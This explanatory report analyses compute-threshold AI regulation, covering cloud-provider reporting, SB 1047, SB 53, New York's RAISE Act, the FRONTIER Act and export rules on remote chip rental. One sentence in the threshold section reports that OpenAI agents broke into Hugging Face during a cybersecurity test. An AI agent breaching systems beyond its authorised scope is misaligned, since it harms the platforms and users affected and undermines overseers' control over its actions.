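Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security used fixed thresholds in its next proposal, in September 2024. Companies in the United States would have to report every quarter if they had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. They would also have to report if they acquired or built a computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster would need about 50,000 H100s to reach that speed with 8-bit operations. The bureau would then ask the companies about matters such as safety-test results and the protection of model weights. It expected no more than 15 companies to cross the thresholds.

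Unlike the January rule, this one would have covered American developers. A cloud provider would have had to report any large cluster it owned, however its customers used it, and the developer would have had to report the training run. The bureau could have checked whether a developer had access to a cluster big enough for the run it described. But the provider would not have had to state who used the cluster or for how long, so the training figures would still have come from the developer alone.

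California's SB 1047, a bill the legislature passed in August 2024, came closer to BSA's idea of a trigger that providers can measure. It used the same cluster speed of 10^20 operations per second, with a lower minimum network speed of 100 gigabits per second. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, which in most cases meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. These duties applied even if the operator did not know that the customer was training one.

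The operator would then identify the customer, ask about the business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would repeat the assessment each time the customer came back for a similar amount of computing. It would keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also have to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

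SB 1047's duties for computing cluster operators would have applied to both American and foreign customers, and operators could have obtained most of the required information. The bill did not require automatic reports, so the attorney general would have needed a reason to request the information. The cluster section also did not require operators to confirm how much computing a finished model had taken. Most of the bill concerned developers, as did most of the public argument about it. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The law California passed a year later put its safety duties on developers.

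### What survived the change of president

President Trump revoked Order 14110, which had called for the September proposal, on 20 January 2025. No final rule appears to have followed. The bureau had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information about industries important to national defence. The revocation did not change that statute, so a later administration could propose a similar rule.

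The revocation of Order 14110 did not affect every duty in the January 2024 proposal equally. That order was the basis for the training reports and for most of the duties concerning foreign resellers. The identity checks on a provider's own foreign customers and Commerce's power to restrict accounts linked to hacking came from Order 13984. Four days before the change of president, the White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025) still listed Order 13984 among the amendments to the national emergency over cyberattacks, and no later order appears to have revoked it.

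Commerce could still use Order 13984 to support a customer identification rule, as long as the president keeps renewing the emergency. It might be able to include some resellers, because the order mentions people who sublease computing as well as those who lease it. Requiring training reports would take a new order or law, and a new order under IEEPA would face the same objections about privacy and legal authority. If Commerce finalised only the customer identification rule, it would roughly follow what Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended in 2024. The government could then find out who the foreign customers were, but providers would have no duty to report what those customers trained.

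Neither the EU's AI Act nor China's Cybersecurity Law requires cloud providers to report customers' training runs. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the company that places the model on the market must then notify the European Commission. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to collect real identities from users of services such as internet access and domain registration.

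## Laws that put the duty on the model developer

While the American proposals for cloud providers stalled, the European Union, California and New York adopted laws that make developers report on their own models. Congress is considering a federal equivalent, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The three laws and the bill all use training compute to decide which models need the most attention, and they leave the developer to calculate it.

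| Law | Trigger | What the developer reports | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | Notice to the European Commission, technical documentation on request, serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office, which can also test the model | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; Commission able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026 |
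| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents, risks from internal use | No compulsory audit; the state attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California, plus a statement of ownership | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; no compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
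| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties by revenue and spending | Much the same as California, plus a statement of ownership | Outside auditors for large developers, licensed ones for the largest | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Bill in the House |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his company supported all three state laws but that the risks now call for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs.

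### Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" to mean the developer of a model, not the cloud company that rents out the chips. Developers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, must keep technical documentation that includes the computing used for training, how long training took and how much energy it consumed. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

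Of the documents these laws require, the EU's documentation overlaps most with what a cloud provider knows. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate training compute with the formula given earlier, within an error of up to 30%. A cloud provider could confirm how many chips were used and for how many hours. But the Commission's power to demand information about a model applies to its developer, so in practice the developer would have to ask its cloud provider for a statement.

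California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks and to send the state a summary every three months of the risks from models it uses internally. It doesn't require the developer to publish its training compute. These duties apply only if the developer itself concludes that a model has passed 10^26 FLOP. If it concludes that none has, it files nothing, and no auditor checks the figure. New York's law works the same way. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's, and the amendments followed in early 2026.

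A cloud provider's statement would be most useful to a regulator when a developer reports nothing. Suppose a developer calculates that its model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If its only provider attests to supplying 10 million H100-hours, the model must be below the threshold, because even at their peak 8-bit speed those chips could do at most 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the provider supplied 80 million hours, the developer could still be right, since it may have used most of them for experiments or for serving customers, but the regulator would have a reason to ask how they were used.

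### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill began as part of a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June. The draft also used 10^26 FLOP, but it covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any duties. The FRONTIER Act removes this minimum and sorts developers into three tiers:

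- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. It must publish a report before releasing the model and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The draft had allowed 15 days.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, register with Commerce and hire an outside auditor every year.
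- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must also hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by Commerce, which reports on its safety measures at least every six months.

The report on each model covers matters such as its release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but it doesn't have to include the training compute. A cloud provider could still help Commerce apply the tiers, because rental bills are much of a developer's spending. The provider's invoices would show how much the customer paid, but not how much of that went to development.

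The bill leaves out the draft's protection for whistleblowers, who could expose a false compute figure.

Kelley (2026) reported on 24 August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill does not appear to have become law.

### Whether auditors could demand a cloud provider's records

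The FRONTIER Act does not require cloud providers to identify customers, keep records or report. Its auditors probably could not demand a provider's records either, although one clause is ambiguous. The yearly auditor "shall be granted timely access" to the records and systems it reasonably needs, but the clause does not specify who must grant it. An auditor might argue that this includes the provider's logs, but the argument is weak because the penalties in that part of the bill apply only to developers. The auditor would also seldom need a log of GPU-hours to decide whether a developer followed its own safety framework, which is the subject of the audit.

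The bill is clearer about the licensed organisations' access, which the developer must grant. They could see OpenAI's contracts, invoices and usage data, but could not compel Oracle to open its own systems. Their reports would have to describe any material limit on their access, which might persuade a developer to get the missing records from its provider. Where the developer and the cloud provider are legally the same company, the data-centre records belong to the developer, and the right of access should cover them.

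Commerce could narrow this gap by regulation. The bill requires it to set minimum requirements for the licensed assessments, and it could perhaps require a signed statement from each cloud provider the developer used. The duty would still fall on the developer, which would have to require the statement in its rental contracts.

Cloud providers are more exposed under the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order lasts 90 days, which the Secretary can renew. An order also binds anyone who knows about it and "acts in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended activity. A cloud provider that knowingly kept supplying chips for a suspended training run could fall under this clause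 and face penalties of up to $10 million a day and, for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison. The provider would also be well placed to confirm that the developer had complied, since it knows whether the machines are still allocated, but the bill does not require it to do so.

Providers may also be the first to notice some incidents. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident, and an intruder may get in through the provider's systems. The developer's 72 hours start only when it learns enough to believe an incident has occurred, and the bill does not require the provider to tell the developer. However, Commerce would have to accept confidential reports from the public, and a provider could presumably use that channel.

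The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including outside certification or attestation of how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A state law covering companies that only rent out chips would probably survive. It is less clear whether a state could apply such a law to Google or Microsoft, which also develop models. The state could argue that a statement about GPU-hours concerns the use of machines, not the management of risk.

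### Capable models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these included some models that had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes, from a further post by McCandlish, that the figures include reinforcement learning. The laws also count this stage of training, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving it out.

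A law with a threshold of 10^26 could still cover Anthropic. A commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than that, and one such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer. But most of the duties apply model by model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has to publish reports, report incidents, and apply its safety framework only for frontier models, so many of the year's Claude releases would be exempt from all three duties. The Secretary also could not use the emergency powers to suspend those releases unless Anthropic had derived them from a model already under an order.

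In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside regulation.

The total number of operations was always an indirect measure. Cravath (2026), a law firm, explains that regulators chose it as an approximation of how advanced a model is, although the model's design and training methods can raise or lower the total significantly. LawAI, a research institute, lists several ways in which a capable model can end up below a threshold:

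- Developers find more efficient algorithms.
- They use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model gains abilities that someone else's computing paid for.
- They let a model do more computing each time it answers. This inference improves the results without adding to the training total.

Lawmakers can deal with part of the distillation problem through definitions. The EU's AI Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. The text that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and later modifications but does not mention the computing used to generate a teacher model's outputs.

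LawAI warns that a threshold can also become too low, once people learn that models of a certain size need no special attention, and recommends that laws include a way to update it. The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to review its threshold every two years and consider advances in algorithms. Commerce may raise the threshold but not lower it, even though those advances are a reason to lower it.

### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

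When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 training operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic (2026) addressed the proposal mainly to the federal government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposal would also limit coverage to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

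Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would give cloud providers more customers to monitor. At 34% utilisation and 16-bit speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 82 million H100-hours, which cost about $163 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8.2 million hours and costs about $16 million. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October to a draft bill by Anthropic that uses the 10^25 figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported him saying that the bill would eventually affect most of Silicon Valley. A test of company size would answer much of this objection, but cloud providers cannot apply one because they do not know their customers' revenue. They could instead report every customer above the computing threshold and let the regulator exclude the small companies.

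A law with a lower threshold is not necessarily stricter. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today.

The number would also go out of date again. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

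### Testing for capability instead

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced the Secure AI Act, S. 5061, in July 2026. The bill defines the models it covers by their performance rather than by a fixed number. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says it covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would design the tests and revise them periodically. At least 21 days before release, the developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights and the software needed to run the model. A developer that refused would be fined at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed on the market. The government could not block the release,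 and the developer could ignore the NSA's advice.

This definition would cover an efficient Claude model that a threshold of 10^26 misses. It would leave the cloud provider with almost nothing to attest, since a provider cannot tell from its records how well a model finds software vulnerabilities. A second bill in Warner's package would make data centres of 25 megawatts or more disclose their electricity and water use. Those figures could help show that a large site was running, but not who was training a model there or which model it was.

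The main reason to keep a compute threshold is that it can be applied before a model exists. A developer knows roughly how much computing a run will take before it starts, and a provider knows when the customer orders the chips. Capabilities can't be tested until the model has been built, and by then its developer may be using it internally and thieves may be able to steal the weights. With a compute threshold, a company also knows in advance whether the law applies. Under a capability test, it might have to wait for the board's results, which depend on how hard the testers try and may understate what the model can do.

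Another possible metric is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit because it does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning and only the developer can measure it.

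Under the EU's AI Act, regulators use training compute to identify models that may need stricter duties, and other evidence to decide which ones do. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and the number of users, and it can change the threshold.

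For this purpose a regulator could count all the computing a customer uses instead of the operations in one run. Providers can measure that total more easily, and a leading developer would find it harder to stay below a threshold based on it. A run of 10^26 FLOP at the price above would cost less than 2% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, so the company would be easy to identify however efficiently it trained each model, but a smaller company that copied its methods would not. backslashN raises this problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because as methods improve and spread, a cluster too small for anyone to monitor may be enough to train a dangerous model.

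## Export rules on renting AI chips remotely

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in another country. US export controls cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country or change hands abroad. When a customer rented chips remotely, the chips stayed where they were and the customer received the results of a calculation. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to these controls. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

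In November 2023 the bureau began to require a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, even if the company was located elsewhere, according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. A seller needed a licence to supply a Beijing company's subsidiary in Japan, but under the two opinions a Japanese-owned data centre could buy the same chips and rent them to that subsidiary. The bureau restated the headquarters test in guidance in 2026 but did not require legitimate data centre operators to stop using chips they already had, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

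The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, is aimed at remote rental but regulates the chips rather than the rental service. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents enough of them to customers from the listed countries, and the data centre may need a licence to start serving such customers. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the bureau's earlier position but doesn't completely overturn it.

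The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips installed in Virginia. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify such customers, but it never finalised the proposal.

### When a licence is necessary

The main provision, § 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, applies when a supplier has "knowledge" that a data centre will give a listed company direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the January 2024 proposal, so a supplier cannot protect itself by choosing not to find out. The bureau will decide licence applications case by case.

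The listed companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. This group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Where a company is incorporated does not determine whether it is listed. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou, China.

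The duty can also arise long after the sale. If a data centre in Japan bought its chips for Japanese customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, the owner, operator or whoever else makes the change must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. American law can apply to a Japanese company because the controls stay with the chip. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule keeps the worldwide scope of an earlier provision covering advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The rule also removes an exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the controls by building a chip into a foreign server.

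Data centres already serving listed companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, and applying by that date is not enough. An operator without a licence would "face future export restrictions", which could be worse than a fine for a company that must keep buying new chips. The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

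### How many chips reach the limit

A significant volume of computing means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Applicants calculate the aggregate TPP for a licence application by adding up the values for the individual chips, according to the copy of the regulations published by CustomsMobile. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can provide 757 of them without passing the limit of 12,000,000. One more would take the total to 12,000,656.

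| Chip | Peak speed, trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |

These are the speeds for ordinary ("dense") calculations. Manufacturers also advertise speeds twice as high for calculations that can skip zeros, but the export regulations do not use those higher speeds.

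TPP avoids one of the problems with counting the operations in a training run. An H100 is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, but TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so it is the same for both. TPP also does not depend on utilisation, so a provider needs only the number and type of chips it has allocated, which are already in its records.

However, TPP measures the chips' maximum speed, not the total computing they have done. At the 34% utilisation assumed earlier, 757 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, and about 15 months to perform 10^25. The limit is therefore far below the size of the clusters developers use for frontier training. The bureau chose a level of computing it considers sufficient for "training or running" advanced models, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

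A low limit also means more customers to investigate. Renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $13 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Heim and colleagues based their case for provider oversight on customers with roughly 60,000 of these chips, and very few customers have that many. A data centre might have dozens of customers near the new limit, and its operator has to find out where each is headquartered.

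An operator that spreads a customer over several sites may still exceed the limit, because the rule adds together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If two linked sites each provide 500 H100s to the same Chinese customer, their combined TPP is 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence. If the sites are separate, each counts as 7.9 million and no licence is needed. A large cloud company that runs its regions as one network might have to count all of them. But if the customer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies, no single operator passes the limit. The customer would then have 7,000 H100s, though it would struggle to use them for one training run.

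It is less clear whether an operator must count different customers together. The bureau's introduction to the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to supplying "companies". Two unrelated Chinese firms with 400 H100s each would be below the limit separately but above it together, so a cautious operator would count them together. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the counting method as key issues for public comment.

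### What a data centre has to find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security expects "robust due diligence" from data centres, which have to find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. Consider an operator in Osaka with three customers:

- The Singapore subsidiary of a robotics company based in Shenzhen rents 500 H100s.
- A Singapore reseller rents 600 H100s and does not name its own customers.
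- An online retailer based in Hangzhou rents 1,000 H100s to recommend products to shoppers.

The operator has to trace the robotics company's ownership from the Singapore subsidiary to the parent in Shenzhen. Company registers and an ownership chart might be enough. The 500 chips are below the limit, so the subsidiary needs no licence if it is the only listed customer.

This calculation is uncertain because the rule covers indirect access through the reseller. If listed companies are using 258 of the reseller's 600 chips, the total for the two customers reaches 758. The operator would need the reseller to disclose its customers and how many chips each one uses, and to report any changes. A reseller might refuse because it fears the operator would approach those customers directly. The operator could then decline the business, or accept it and risk a later finding that it had ignored an obvious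 possibility.

Ownership is sometimes less clear than in the Shenzhen example. Suppose a Chinese investment fund holds 40% of a Singapore start-up and the founders hold the rest. The start-up may have neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent in China, so the 40% stake alone does not determine whether a licence is needed. The operator still has to know about the stake, because the fund may control the company through voting rights or an agreement with the founders.

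American export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. A careful operator would keep the ownership documents, the contract, the allocation of chips on each date and the customer's account of how it uses them. The operator could use these records to defend itself if the bureau later claimed that it had known about a prohibited customer, and to support a formal attestation about who used the chips if a future law required one.

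### The exception for recommender systems

The Hangzhou retailer's 1,000 H100s have a TPP of 15.8 million, well above the limit. But no licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose products and posts. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other advanced AI.

This exception depends on what the customer runs, so the operator cannot apply it using only ownership documents and a chip count. Recommender systems and language models can use the same hardware, and many companies have both. ByteDance, for example, runs the video app Douyin and develops the Doubao language models. If it rented 5,000 chips for Douyin's recommendations, it could later use them for Doubao without ordering more. Its use would then go from exempt to needing a licence, but the operator's allocation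 records would not change.

An operator could ask the customer for a written description of the system, forbid other uses in the contract and reserve the right to inspect. It could also compare the customer's pattern of use with the description, although its usual records do not directly show what a job computes. A statement made at the start of the contract would not be enough, because the exception applies only while the qualifying use continues.

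The exception spares ordinary shopping and social media services from a licensing process designed for a different threat. But it also lets Chinese companies keep access to large numbers of advanced chips, and the bureau has to rely on foreign data centres to detect any change in the workload. This reliance is the closest the rule comes to making providers verify what customers run, one of the roles Heim and colleagues proposed, but it applies only when someone uses the exception.

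### Whether anyone has to sign

The bureau's summary of § 744.24 describes a duty for data centres to investigate and, above the limit, to get a licence. It contains no requirement to sign a certification about their customers. An operator that concludes it has no listed customers above the limit therefore appears to have nothing to file. The government would learn about a mistake only through an investigation, an informant or another company's report.

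The rule may still lead indirectly to signed statements. An operator applying for a licence has to describe the transaction to the government, and export law penalises false statements in an application. A chip supplier that wants evidence for its own files can also require a signed statement about customers as a condition of sale.

Under a second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers at higher risk of passing them on to other countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster specifies that the party shipping or transferring the chips files these reports. The reports could help the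 bureau trace chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia, but the bureau could not tell from the chips' location alone who rents them.

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau had issued in January 2025 at the end of the Biden administration, came closer to a provider's attestation. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different treatment for different groups of countries, and controlled the export of some models' weights. For certain shipments to 18 favoured places, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, the company receiving the chips had to certify that it would not transfer them elsewhere. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that this promise also covered renting out access to the chips. If the shipments exceeded 253 million TPP in total, or about 16,000 H100s,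 the bureau had to receive the certification before the first export.

That certification would have been a signed commitment about future rentals, not a report on past ones. A data centre operator could have signed it honestly and unknowingly broken it a year later if a customer sublet the chips. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally does so.

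### Certifications for chip sales to China

American export policy already requires certifications about remote users in one case, the export of some AI chips to China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for these exports with case-by-case review from 15 January 2026. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200 and the MI325X.

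To qualify, the exporter must provide several certifications. Some concern supply. For example, the total TPP it exports to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount of the same product it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Others concern people who would use the chips remotely:

- The exporter must confirm that no military or military-intelligence user, and no party under certain sanctions, will get remote access.
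- It must obtain a description of the recipient's customer identification procedures and give it to the bureau.
- It must list the intended remote users located in, or controlled by a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
- If the recipient rents out computing, the exporter must verify that the recipient will not transfer weights trained on the chips to any user missing from the application, unless the bureau authorises it.

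These are in effect signed attestations, and they cover matters that the November rule leaves to a data centre's own investigation. However, the exporter is responsible for them. Nvidia would have to certify facts about a Chinese cloud company's customers using information from that company. If the company left a customer off the list, Nvidia's certification could be wrong even though Nvidia had repeated what it was told. The list also gives the intended users at the time of the application, so it can become outdated as the cloud company's customers change.

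The policy requires independent attestation of the hardware. A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial interest in the deal, must test a sample from every shipment and certify that the chips perform as described. The policy does not require a similar inspection of the customer list, which is harder to confirm, although the bureau says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate.

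The bureau expected the change to produce 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which is hard to believe for a filing that includes another company's identification procedures and a list of its users.

Under the two policies, the bureau also treats the same Chinese company differently depending on how it gets the chips. It reviews case by case if the company wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, or if it rents them above the new limit from a Japanese operator. But if the company wants to buy them for its own data centre in Japan, the bureau presumes refusal, even though the chips would be outside China.

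### Chip makers' own checks

The knowledge test gives Nvidia a reason to investigate its customers' customers. If Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to a cloud company and has strong reason to think a Chinese developer will rent them, it needs a licence. Nvidia has reportedly demanded customer lists from cloud companies.

A chip maker has more influence over a cloud company than most auditors because it can withhold the next delivery. It also knows how many chips it has sold to each buyer, so it can notice when a buyer's listed customers are too small to need them all. But a customer list may leave out the customers of resellers, and it does not show how anyone uses the chips.

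Cloud companies have good reasons to resist sharing their customer lists with Nvidia. The lists are valuable, and Google and Amazon design chips that compete with Nvidia's. If Nvidia learned which developers rented its chips and how many, it could use the information to sell to them directly or to decide whom to supply first. A regulator could receive the same lists under legal limits on how it uses them.

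Chip makers also earn money from the sales they are supposed to question. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, which bought its AI chips, and says some of those chips may have gone to China. The case is under investigation and does not establish that Nvidia knew about any diversion. Because a supplier might lose that much business by refusing a suspicious customer, its own checks are a weak substitute for independent ones.

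### Legal criticism and the bill in Congress

The bureau issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. Johnson reports that the bureau relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export rules from the usual procedure. It will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and could then amend the rule. The deadline for data centres already serving Chinese customers to have a licence is 29 days after the comment period ends, so most will have to apply before they know whether the rule will change.

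The rule's origin is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. The officials who must interpret the 12 million limit and the recommender exception may not be the people who devised them, though this does not make the rule invalid.

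Lawyers' most serious objection is to the rule's treatment of past rentals. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before November, and advises operators to consider their enforcement risk. Those operators could reply that the bureau had twice published its opinion that selling computing capacity was outside its controls. The bureau could answer that supplying chips for a company with a Chinese parent already required a licence, and that renting a whole data centre to such a company was little different from buying the chips for it. The operators' argument is stronger for those whose customers rented ordinary cloud services than for one that bought its chips to serve a single Chinese tenant.

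Congress could settle part of the legal question by giving the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access to AI chips. The House passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, presented the vote as the end of geographical limits on the controls, but a House vote alone does not change the law, and the Senate does not appear to have passed the bill.

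The bill would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled chip over a network, much as it regulates the chip's export. The department would no longer have to connect each rental to a shipment or a change of use abroad. It could also write rules for chips that never leave the United States, such as those a Chinese company might rent in Virginia. The bill would not itself require cloud providers to attest to how customers use the chips, so Commerce would still have to write that requirement.

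## What a provider can measure from its own records

A law requiring cloud providers to attest to their customers' use of AI chips would work only if providers had the data to do so. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that, besides billing records, providers already collect data on network traffic and power draw to find faults and improve their service.

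### The records

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Type and number of chips, the network between them, start and end dates | Whether the customer used them, and for what |
| Allocation log | Which machines each account had, and when | Whether the machines worked on the same job |
| GPU-hours | Total time billed | Idle time, and how fast the chips worked |
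| Network traffic | Which machines exchanged data, and how much entered or left the cluster | What the data were |
| Power draw | When chips were busy, and sometimes a rhythm typical of training | The number of operations |
| Hardware counters | Each chip's activity, memory use, temperature and clock speed | Which model the work was for |

Contracts, allocation logs and GPU-hours are the hardest for a customer to falsify because the provider's own systems produce them, but they show only what the customer could have done.

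Network records help a provider narrow down what a customer is running. Two machines that cannot communicate within a cluster are unlikely to be part of the same large job. During a training run, machines exchange a lot of data with one another and very little with the internet, whereas a public chatbot constantly receives questions and returns answers over the internet.

Power readings help a provider separate busy hours from idle ones. If the chips in a 90-day rental were idle for ten days, the provider can lower its upper limit on the customer's computing by a ninth. It cannot easily use power readings to narrow the estimate further, because power use does not rise in proportion to the number of operations the chips perform.

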